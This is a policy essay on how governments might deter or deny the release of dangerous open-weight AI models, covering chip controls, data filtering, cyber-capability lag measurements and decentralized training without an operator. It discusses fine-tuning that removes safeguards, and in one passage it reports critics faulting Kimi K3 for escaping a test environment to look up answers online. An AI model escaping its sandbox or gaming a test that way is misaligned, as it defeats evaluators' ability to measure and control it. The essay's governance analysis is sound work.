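Storing a copy of the largest models is much easier than running one, so even after release a state has some influence through the companies that rent out servers. That influence weakens as models that fit on a home computer improve. It also depends on cloud companies knowing what their customers are running, which many customers would consider an intrusion.

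### Which losses of control governments could reverse

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett lists fifteen developments that could cause governments to lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Barnett works at MIRI, which favors strict limits on AI development.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Cheating on chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |
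| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips or of new production; distributed training; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient training methods; entirely new methods; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; release of models that can run and copy themselves without people |

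Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help to build another model that could, or be modified to do either. An open-weight model may therefore qualify even if it is harmless as published.

Barnett gives developing a dangerous model the same rating as releasing it. Ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips, along with snapshots saved during training, and a government that deleted them all could not prove it to a rival. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, so he wants governments to prevent the training of dangerous models, not just their release. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which inspectors can find, while running it takes only a few.

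The shared rating hides a difference that matters for deterrence. If a company trains a dangerous model and keeps it private, officials can still watch the company and threaten the few people who have access. Barnett accepts that if a developer shared weights with a limited group, the authorities might be able to stop them from spreading further, though they could not be sure of it. After a public release, the authorities would not know whom to approach. His ratings are also one researcher's judgments, without numbers to support them.

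Barnett lists weak deterrence among the reversible losses, because a state that has let threats lapse can start enforcing them again. But he also describes how weak deterrence can cause limits on research to fail, which can lead to the development of a dangerous model and then to its release. Even if a government restored its credibility within a year, weights published during the lapse would stay available.

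### Threats made after release

A developer that has published a model's weights can delete its own page and ask hosting sites to delete theirs, but it cannot ensure that nobody has the model, which is what the state wants. If officials promise to punish the developer until the model is gone, the developer has no more reason to obey than Qaddafi had.

The state could instead threaten everyone who has a copy, but it could not identify most of them, and each would know that deleting one copy makes no difference while thousands remain. Britain's law on tools for making child abuse images is a rare exception, because those tools have almost no legitimate users.

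After a developer releases a model's weights, officials can still make the company stop running the model for customers or hand over training records that would help defenders understand it. Punishing one developer may also deter others. But the punishment should leave the developer something to lose, because a company already facing ruin over its first release risks nothing more by publishing a second.

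Counterterrorism officials faced part of this problem with Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born preacher who joined al-Qaida's branch in Yemen and recorded many hours of lectures in fluent English. An American drone killed him in September 2011, but people kept listening to the recordings. Investigators linked them to the brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013 and to one of the two attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in 2015. In 2017 YouTube removed most of his videos. The New York Times reported that a search for his name returned 18,600 results in November, down from more than 70,000 earlier that autumn, and that many of the remaining results were news reports or criticism of him.

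YouTube's removal of al-Awlaki's lectures probably did more good than removing a model from one site would. Some of his listeners found him while browsing, so taking the lectures down could prevent some recruitment. But someone who wants a particular model for a crime will search for it by name.

Authors can also weaken their own words by repudiating them, so a state may still gain something by threatening them after publication. Sayyid Imam al-Sharif, an Egyptian ideologue whose books al-Qaida had used to justify killing, published a repudiation of terrorism from prison in 2007. Readers could suspect that his jailers had pressured him, but Ayman al-Zawahiri thought it damaging enough to answer with a book. A developer's repudiation would not weaken a released model, because the model works equally well whatever its developer later writes about it.

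### A hundred developers

Because copies of released weights last, a government has to care whether anyone publishes a dangerous model at all. Suppose 100 developers could publish one and each has a 10% chance of doing so, so that ten publish on average. If the government's threats cut each developer's chance to 1%, the average falls to one.

The chance that at least one publishes falls much less. If n developers decide independently and each publishes with probability p,

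chance of at least one release = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 100 developers independently has a 10% chance of releasing a model's weights, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 99.997%. If each has a 1% chance, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To bring it down to 5%, the government would have to cut each developer's chance to about 0.05%, one two-hundredth of the original 10%.

Suppose 100 terrorist cells each have a 10% chance of carrying out a bombing that kills 20 people. The expected number of deaths is 100 × 0.1 × 20 = 200. If threats cut each cell's chance to 1%, expected deaths fall by 90%, to 20, even though an attack somewhere remains likely. Now suppose 100 developers each independently have a 10% chance of publishing a dangerous model, and one published model can do all the harm that ten could. Cutting each developer's chance to 1% prevents only about 37% of the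 expected harm, because the chance that at least one publishes falls only from nearly 100% to about 63%.

The calculation for developers relies on three assumptions: that there are 100 of them, that they decide independently, and that one release is enough.

A hundred developers is too high a figure for the most capable models and too low for simple modifications, so the table shows what the same 90% cut achieves with different numbers of developers.

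| Capable developers | Chance of a release at 10% each | Chance of a release at 1% each | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 4.9% | 88% |
| 20 | 88% | 18% | 79% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 63% | 37% |

Deterrence works almost as well against five developers as it does against terrorists, but the number of developers grows. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $11 million in two years at the slower rate, and about $28,000 at the faster one. Even at the slower rate, many more organizations could afford it. The chance that someone publishes also grows over time, even if the number of developers stays fixed. If five developers each have a 1% chance of publishing each year, the chance that at least one does so within ten years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%.

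Developers don't decide independently, and the chance of a release depends heavily on how their decisions are connected. With 100 developers whose chances of publishing average 1%, the chance that at least one publishes would be 63% if they decided independently. It falls to 1% if either all of them publish or none do, and rises to 100% if exactly one always publishes because the others' restraint leaves a reward to claim.

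This gives a state a reason to prefer measures that restrain all developers at once, such as an agreement between Washington and Beijing that binds all the leading companies. Threatening developers one at a time may push them toward the worse case, in which each laboratory that withholds its weights makes publishing more attractive to the next, as OpenAI did by keeping GPT-3 private.

Whether one release is enough to cause most of the harm depends on the type of harm. For a model that could guide somebody through making a pathogen, one release may be more than enough. For image models of private individuals it clearly isn't, because each new file harms a different person. Preventing 90% of the files therefore prevents roughly 90% of the harm, as with bombings. Hacking falls somewhere between because defenders can repair the weaknesses a model finds. A second release of equal ability then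 adds little, but a stronger one can find new weaknesses.

### The months between closed and open models

Closed models usually acquire an ability before open ones do. Their owners can monitor and ban users, and defenders can use the models to find weaknesses before anyone can download an equivalent. A government can use the length of the lag between closed and open models to judge how much time it has, and roughly how much more it could gain by delaying an open release.

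In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measures how long open-weight models take to match closed ones at hacking. Testers gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from data analyst to expert level. They also tested the models in a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. They then matched each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that had done about as well.

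| Source | Ability measured | Open-weight model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, when published | 64 days |
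| Raschka | General ability | Ergo, when published | 175 days |

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, gives the figure for GLM-5.3, a later model from Z.ai. Raschka compares the date a company published its weights with the date a closed model first reached the same score. Companies may have reached those scores earlier in private, so a government that counts only public models may underestimate how far ahead the leading laboratories are. If it counts from a model that outside defenders could not use, it overestimates how long they have had to prepare.

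The estimated lag of open models behind closed ones is mostly longer for hacking than for general ability, but also less certain. UK AISI treats its network tests as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer of them, and its simulated networks have no active defenders. It also warns that the latest open models matched closed ones from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in hacking that open models may take longer to match.

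Results for Kimi K3 support the warning. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that K3 reached step 17 of the 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in the same evaluations. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work in these tests.

Cost may matter to criminals as much as a model's ability. At the developers' advertised prices, a long attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro was weaker than the others, but an attacker with many possible victims could afford many failed attempts.

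Delaying a release by a few months can prevent harm if defenders use the time. Suppose they need six months to repair most of the weaknesses that a new closed model can find. If an equivalent open model appears after four months, it is especially useful to attackers for the next two. A threat that delays the release by two more months removes that advantage, even though the model is eventually released. Delay is a more attainable aim for deterrence than preventing release permanently, but the 63% figure does not account for its benefit. Delay is worth less in biology, where a defense can take years to develop.

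A wave of disclosures of critical software weaknesses in October 2026, which people called "Black October", tested the argument about repair. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has long supported open models, describes it as the moment when the hacking risks of AI began to materialize (Lambert, 2026). He thought the strain on emergency security teams "seems like the system working", since more people were repairing software, but he expected the rise in discovered weaknesses to take a long time to level off. If he is right, defenders can limit the damage from a release but may need much longer than the four to seven months that AISI measured.

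### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can practice denial by making a model less dangerous before publishing it, whether or not any government is making threats. Unlike a threat, a protection inside the weights goes wherever the file goes, so it can hinder an anonymous user whom no official will ever find.

Most companies train a finished model to refuse harmful requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them remains in the model. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers of open models can therefore only hope to make this difficult, which is still useful if it takes more effort and money than most people would spend.

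Early attempts to make safeguards harder to remove had disappointing results. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues trained models to keep their safeguards during hostile fine-tuning, and reported that the protection held for hundreds of training steps. Later that year Qi and colleagues repeated such tests and found that protections could fail when they changed small details of the experiment, even the random seed. A developer who had already released weights because of the original tests could not have recalled them.

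Data filtering is meant to keep a model from learning dangerous material in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues tested it in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). Their filter screened training documents in stages and removed those on topics related to biological weapons. They then trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text, to compare otherwise similar models.

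Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of those topics, with no observed loss of ability elsewhere. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, while earlier methods had rarely survived more than a few dozen steps. This is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the models' original training data, and a government laboratory or a well-funded criminal group could afford to train further.

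The filtered models could also use dangerous information if someone included it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore works best for knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere.

Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training but also removed many harmless documents. The two papers share some authors, so this is not an outside assessment. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that filtering cut a model's above-chance accuracy on questions about dangerous weapons by a third, while OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss proved ineffective. Companies seldom publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why one filter worked and another did not.

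Casper and colleagues find that, across these studies, filtering seems to produce durable protection when developers remove a whole field of science or engineering, but seems to fail against simple tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to answer harmful requests. They leave open whether it can work for abilities closely tied to useful ones, such as hacking, since a model that can repair a program's weaknesses has to be able to find them.

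In the earlier decision rule, denial adds effort to the expected punishment that a person weighs against the benefit. The hypothetical uploader expected a benefit of 4.75 and a punishment of 2, so he went ahead. If restoring a dangerous ability also took effort worth 3, the punishment and effort would total 5, and he would give up without anyone having identified him. The committed attacker expected a benefit of 300 and a punishment of 50, so the effort would have to be worth 250 to stop him.

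Only one person has to remove a model's safeguards and publish the result. Misusers can also choose the model with the weakest protection. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could freely publish, with hardly any evaluation, a model that another considered too dangerous to release. A careful developer's filter therefore protects the public only until a careless developer publishes an equally capable model.

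### Moonshot's cut to K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering training material to limit hacking ability, the case that researchers had left open. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training after the initial stage. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company had seen its models get steadily better at exploiting software weaknesses as it added this later training. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the practice tasks. It removed both before publishing the model and kept the ordinary programming material.

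The company then compared the released model with a version trained without the removals. It tested them on recently disclosed weaknesses in real software such as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Each model received a program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
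|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removals | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the figures for DeepSeek's model and K3. The removals doubled the share of tasks the new model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without them it would have been 57.2 points better than K3, so they took away only about a sixth of the gain.

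The reduction in the model's success rate provides almost no deterrence by denial against an attacker who has a choice of targets. If he needs to break into only one of two programs, and the model's chances are the same as in Moonshot's test and independent for each program, the unfiltered version would succeed with at least one of them 99.1% of the time (1 − 0.095²), and the released version 96.4% of the time (1 − 0.19²). The test also measured the model as Moonshot released it, not after other people had trained it further, so it doesn't show how durable even this reduction is.

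The removals look better when judged by what the release added to the models already available to the public. According to Moonshot, the full-strength version would have been better at hacking than DeepSeek's open model, and the released version was worse. If one release is enough to make a capability public, a developer does little extra harm by publishing a model weaker than one anybody can already download. Moonshot reasoned similarly, saying it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Maier adds that the company also described K3.1 Pro as weaker at hacking than closed models that had been public for at least three months.

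OpenAI had made a similar comparison in August 2025. Before releasing gpt-oss, its researchers trained a private copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and found that it still fell short of OpenAI's closed model o3.

A rule of this kind sets no fixed limit, because whenever closed models improve, it lets open ones improve by the same amount a few months later. It also treats an ability that a company can monitor and withdraw as equivalent to one that nobody can. The case for the rule is that it gives defenders a head start and burdens developers little enough that they might accept it, since a business customer who wants a programming assistant loses almost nothing from the delay.

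Nobody outside Moonshot can say how far threats influenced the decision. American officials had spoken of sanctions in July, and critics had faulted K3 in August for escaping from a test environment to look up answers online. AsiaOne reports that a week before Moonshot's announcement, Beijing proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious software. Moonshot must have started work on the model before that draft appeared, though a company in Beijing may have known it was coming. If threats did play a part, Moonshot responded much as Defense Distributed and Civitai had, by giving up a narrow part of its product and going ahead with the rest.

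Moonshot also offered K3.1 Pro through its own service for twelve days before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend such staged releases because a developer who learns of a danger during that period can still change its plans. Outside testers have to be ready to test the model in that time. In July, UK AISI planned to test K3 after Moonshot had published its weights, when the results could still help defenders but could no longer affect the release.

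## Decentralized training and the missing operator

Moonshot could hold back K3.1 Pro's weights for twelve days because no one else had them. Decentralized training, in which independent participants pool their computers over the internet, could leave nobody with that control. Some of its developers want networks that run with no organizer. If they succeed, a state trying to stop a dangerous model would have nobody to threaten, even before the model's release.

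### Training in rounds

In ordinary training, thousands of chips in one data center analyze a batch of text, improve the weights slightly and share the improvement with one another several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. A home connection is far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training DeepSeek's V3, a model with 671 billion weights, in this way over a typical home upload link would take about 5,000 years.

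Developers get around this by making participants communicate less often and send less each time. The run behind *Covenant-72B* worked in rounds:

1. Every participant started with an identical copy of the model and trained it alone for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes.
2. Each participant worked out how much every weight had changed. From every block of 4,096 changes it kept the 64 largest and rounded them to two bits each. It carried most of the remainder into the next round, so small changes that kept pointing the same way eventually got through.
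3. Participants uploaded these compressed updates to online storage.
4. A validator, a program that checks contributions, measured whether each update improved the model's predictions. It compared the improvement on the participant's assigned text with that on other text, to catch people who had copied someone else's work, and selected up to 20 updates.
5. Every participant downloaded the selected updates, averaged them and applied the average, so that all the copies matched again.

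Each participant sent one of every 64 changes, using 14 bits for each change it sent, two for the value and 12 for the position. Sending all 64 at 32 bits each would have taken 2,048 bits, so the update was about 146 times smaller. For a model with 72 billion weights, that is about 2 gigabytes instead of 288. Participants also shared updates only once every 30 steps, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had shared everything at every step. Communication took about 70 seconds a round.

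Training this way is less efficient because the copies drift apart between rounds. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which going from one participant to eight was like losing a third of the computing power. If that pattern continued, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computing as a single data center to match its result.

### One owner or many

Large companies use some of the same methods for a different purpose. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls a training run distributed if a central organization coordinates computers in several distant places, and decentralized if a community provides the computers and no central organization coordinates the work.

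Writers often confuse decentralized training with distributed training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* uses "decentralized" for a run spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, which Kryś and colleagues would call distributed. The difference matters a great deal for deterrence, because if Google trains a model at twelve sites, a government can still threaten Google.

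Kryś and colleagues define decentralized training so strictly that, as they acknowledge, no training protocol yet fully meets the definition. Their own example, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, had a company behind it. Most people in the field go by who owns the computers, and by that standard several projects count as decentralized, though all of them have organizers.

### The record so far

The table uses the rule of six operations per weight for every token of training data.

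| Model | Organizer | Date | Weights | Operations | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants, with up to 112 chips at once |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 2025 | 40 billion | About 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | March 2026 | 72 billion | About 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with enough hardware, at least 70 in all |
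| Teutonic-I | A team on the Bittensor network | August 2026 | 8.6 billion | Unknown | Anyone |

Covenant-72B is the largest publicly known decentralized training run to be completed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. Training it took less than a fifth of the computing planned for Marin's current model, and less than 5% of the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk.

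The gap with the leading companies is much wider. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest decentralized models had used about a thousandth of the computing behind models such as xAI's Grok 4. Decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, and leading companies' runs about fivefold. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

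The faster trend seems to have slowed. Twenty-fold growth would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2026, some 25 times larger than Covenant-72B. Epoch AI did not expect the trend to close the gap this decade anyway, because few organizers could gather enough chips. One of its benchmarks was Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could complete about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to cross the European threshold but far short of today's leading models.

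Operation counts are also an imperfect measure of the danger. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I* describes a contest in which each entrant took the current best model, improved it by any method and submitted the result. A challenger replaced the champion only if it predicted the same passages of text measurably better. In 70 days the organizers ran 2,163 of these comparisons, and challengers won 203. The organizers published the best winner, which scored 75.3% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B, with about an eighth as many weights.

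### Whom a state could threaten

Training a model takes several jobs, and a state could look for a coercible target in each of them.

| Job | Covenant-72B | Nous Research's Psyche network |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model and data | Covenant AI | Nous Research |
| Writing the software | Covenant AI | Nous Research |
| Coordinating the rounds | A validator, using the Bittensor blockchain | A program on the Solana blockchain |
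| Checking the work | The validator | Other participants |
| Storing updates or saved models | Cloudflare, an American internet company | Participants and Hugging Face |
| Supplying chips | Participants, paid in cryptocurrency | Participants |

The companies that write the software are the easiest to reach. Prime Intellect sells computing power and training services, and its staff publish under their own names. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) announced a new version of the company's coding assistant, which already had more than 300,000 downloads. Nous Research was close to raising at least $75 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* (2026). The round would be more than half of the $145 million that Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 for six leading start-ups in the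 field combined. A government could frighten the investors in a company seeking that much money.

Some of these companies have also controlled access to the chips. In an early Prime Intellect run, people could contribute only by renting chips through the company's platform, according to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*. When the company later trained INTELLECT-3 on a larger scale, it used ordinary centralized training.

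Tokens give a state a different kind of leverage. Bittensor, the network on which Covenant-72B ran, rewards contributors with cryptocurrency. When Covenant AI announced in April 2026 that it was leaving, Bittensor's main token fell from $338 to $285 within two hours. A government could threaten the exchanges where people sell the token, which are mostly registered companies. Threatening token holders would achieve nothing, because most of them can't decide what the network trains. If the exchanges dropped the token, contributors worldwide would earn less, including those officials couldn't identify. Civitai's trouble with card processors suggests this could work quickly. Dropping the token would also hurt everyone who uses Bittensor for other purposes.

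### A release needs one person, a run needs many

A decentralized training run depends on many hardware contributors at once, which helps a state trying to stop it through deterrence, even though the contributors seem hard to target because they are numerous and often anonymous. If the state deters most of them, the rest may not be able to finish the run. When 100 developers could each publish a dangerous model, deterring most of them achieves little because one release is enough.

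Suppose that 24 contributors are active, about the average for Covenant-72B, and that a run needs at least ten to continue. If a threat independently drives away each contributor with a probability of 90%, the chance that ten or more stay is about one in 20,000. A threat that drives away only half of them would fail about 85% of the time. (The minimum of ten and both probabilities are invented.)

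The remaining contributors could continue training more slowly. Each Covenant participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips, and eight chips processed about 11.8 million tokens a round. At that rate, one participant working alone would have needed about three and a half years to process the group's 1.1 trillion tokens.

Real networks attract replacements for contributors who leave. Covenant AI set the rewards so that there were usually more contributors than the 24 places, and on average about 17 of those 24 had their work included in a round. A contributor who left because of an American threat could make room for one in a country that ignored it. Still, participation fell low enough during the run that the organizers had to lengthen the training schedule, so a threat that discouraged contributors would probably delay a run before it stopped one.

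Most contributors are also weakly committed, which Trager and Zagorcheva's theory treats as an advantage for the deterrer. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains that chip owners can leave Psyche at short notice if they find more profitable work. Somebody renting out idle hardware has little reason to risk prosecution for a particular model. These contributors are hard to find, but many use chips in commercial data centers, whose operators know their customers. The newsletter issue *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes the Covenant run as having about 20 participants with eight B200 chips each, so it used about 160 expensive chips rather than thousands of home computers.

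Networks of home computers, like the one that trained Pluralis-8B, would be harder to police. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1* is a model whose weights are still random, which volunteers can train together. It has about 657 million weights, less than a hundredth as many as Covenant-72B.

### Is there an off switch?

Kryś and colleagues worry that a fully decentralized network would be impossible to shut down, which they call the "no off-switch" problem. Even after a company publishes a large model's weights, a government can still intervene at the data centers that run it for many users. If computers coordinated directly with one another, they could train a model, and perhaps run it, without any such point of control.

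Developers present the lack of an operator as an achievement. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* says that programs on the Solana blockchain coordinate the network's runs with "no human intermediary". It also describes which models the network will train next and which datasets Nous Research is mixing for them. The program may control the sequence of events in a run, but the company chooses the run. Psyche also started with approved participants, and a run pauses if too few are connected. The Tornado Cash ruling on contracts that no one controls suggests that a judge could not give the program an order, but she could give one to the company.

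Organizers persist partly because open networks lack a practical way to check that strangers have done the work they claim. Honest computers produce slightly different results from the same calculation, so strict checks reject honest work, while lax ones let saboteurs subtly alter the model. Nous Research called a practical solution an open problem. Until somebody solves it, a network has to approve its participants or rely on a trusted validator, and either way somebody has the power to exclude people. Research on removing the central organizer continues, but *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) reports a shared training test in which a coordinator still merged the updates. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* says a fully decentralized system "appears possible", which is a claim about the future.

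### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

In April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of secretly controlling a network that was presented as having no controller. Three people hold the keys needed to upgrade Bittensor. Dare called this arrangement "decentralization theatre" and said that Steeves effectively controlled all three, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* (2026). He also alleged that Steeves had cut off payments to Covenant AI's projects and sold tokens to put pressure on the company.

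Steeves denied it. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) quotes him as saying that he cannot suspend payments and has no privileges beyond those of other token holders. He said that he had sold some of his holdings in Covenant AI's projects and that this changed their payments just as anyone's trading would. He did not respond to the claim about the three keyholders.

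If Dare is right, a state could stop or redirect projects on Bittensor by threatening one man. If Steeves is right, the state would have a weaker target, although a big investor's sales would still affect what contributors earn. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Denials are weak evidence because the Tornado Cash prosecutions gave anyone who runs such a network a legal reason to deny it.

On June 2, less than two months after Covenant AI left Bittensor, the Teutonic contest began in the slot Covenant AI had used. A state that had forced Covenant AI to quit would have gained a few weeks. But the new contest had an organizer too. Steeves is the first named author of the Teutonic report, and during the contest somebody adjusted the mix of data on which the models competed.

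### Cells and ceasefires

Terrorist groups have also tried to hide or remove their central leadership. In the late 1970s the Provisional IRA reorganized much of its force into small cells so that a captured member could betray only a few others. Its leadership still decided on the ceasefires of 1994 and 1997, and most members obeyed. The British government could not find every cell, but it could bargain with people who were able to deliver a ceasefire.

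The American white supremacist Louis Beam promoted "leaderless resistance" from the 1980s. Its followers share a cause and choose their own attacks, so nobody can call a ceasefire for them. But groups that look leaderless may still have leaders. Many people at first thought the four men who bombed London's transport system in 2005 were a local group acting on its own, but evidence later emerged that al-Qaida had trained their ringleader in Pakistan.

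Current training networks resemble the IRA more than Beam's followers. Their organizers can decide what to train, which data to leave out and whether to publish, so a state can bargain with them. For example, it could offer to leave small runs alone if the organizers tested models from larger runs before release.

The networks also depend on their centers more than the IRA's cells did. A cell that had lost touch with its commanders could still plant a bomb with the explosives it had. A Covenant contributor who loses the validator has a half-trained model and, within half an hour, nothing to average it with. This dependence would disappear if participants could reliably check and merge one another's work. Once the run is finished, the model can survive without the network, because the weights persist wherever people have copied them.

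### Controlling the chips

Some researchers think governments can control AI even if there is no operator to threaten, because every training run needs chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists three advantages of regulating computing power over regulating data or finished models: large training runs use a lot of electricity in physical places, governments can restrict sales of advanced chips, and they can count operations. Barnett adds that a handful of factories make nearly all of the best AI chips, so tracking new chips is much easier than finding those already sold.

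Kryś and colleagues agree that export controls will still matter. Sharing updates less often lets people use scattered chips, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips a model needs. Big companies can also adopt any improvement that decentralized projects invent, and will probably stay ahead.

Chip controls suit frontier models much better than models like Covenant-72B. Training Covenant-72B took about 160 chips at a time, while Epoch AI put the world's stock in late 2025 at the equivalent of 15.7 million of Nvidia's older H100s. No export rule can make chips scarce enough to stop a project of Covenant's size. If researchers keep finding more efficient methods, dangerous models may one day need no more chips than Covenant-72B did.

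Officials would then have to watch smaller clusters. They can get some information from power use, cloud billing records and, as Barnett suggests, internet providers or intelligence agencies. These methods work better for large data centers than for scattered machines, and watching small clusters would intrude on many more innocent owners. For now, detecting decentralized training is hardly a problem, because Bittensor records contributions on a public blockchain and Nous Research shows its runs on a public dashboard.

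A more direct method is to build counters into chips to record how much computing each one does. Ansari reports an estimate that the counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely. If Epoch AI's two trends hold, decentralized runs might catch up before those five and a half to eight years are over. The counters would work as denial or simple defense, so they would not require knowing whom to retaliate against. They would also constrain companies, universities and hobbyists who have done nothing wrong.

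### How to tell that the operator has gone

A network's claim to have no operator can be partly checked. Blockchain records usually show whether anyone can still change a program. The developers of Tornado Cash gave up that power in 2020, while three people could still upgrade Bittensor in 2026. The claim would also be more credible if the network began training a model that its founders had neither proposed nor paid for, or kept running after losing its main validator, storage company and place on Hugging Face.

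The collapse of a token would be a harder test of whether a network has an operator. Contributors might keep working because they cared about the model, as Folding@home's volunteers contributed because they cared about medical research. They would then be much harder to deter than people renting out idle chips. If most of them left, whoever had supported the token's value would have been a kind of operator.

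The strongest evidence that no one controls a network would be an operator's failed attempt to stop it. Suppose a court ordered Nous Research to end a run, the company did everything it could to comply, and the participants finished the model anyway. That would be hard to explain if the company were still in charge. Such evidence would matter most for a model large enough to be dangerous, since a network the size of CrowdGPT's could be leaderless and threaten no one. Covenant AI's departure from Bittensor came closest to such a test, but the company wanted to leave the network, not shut it down.
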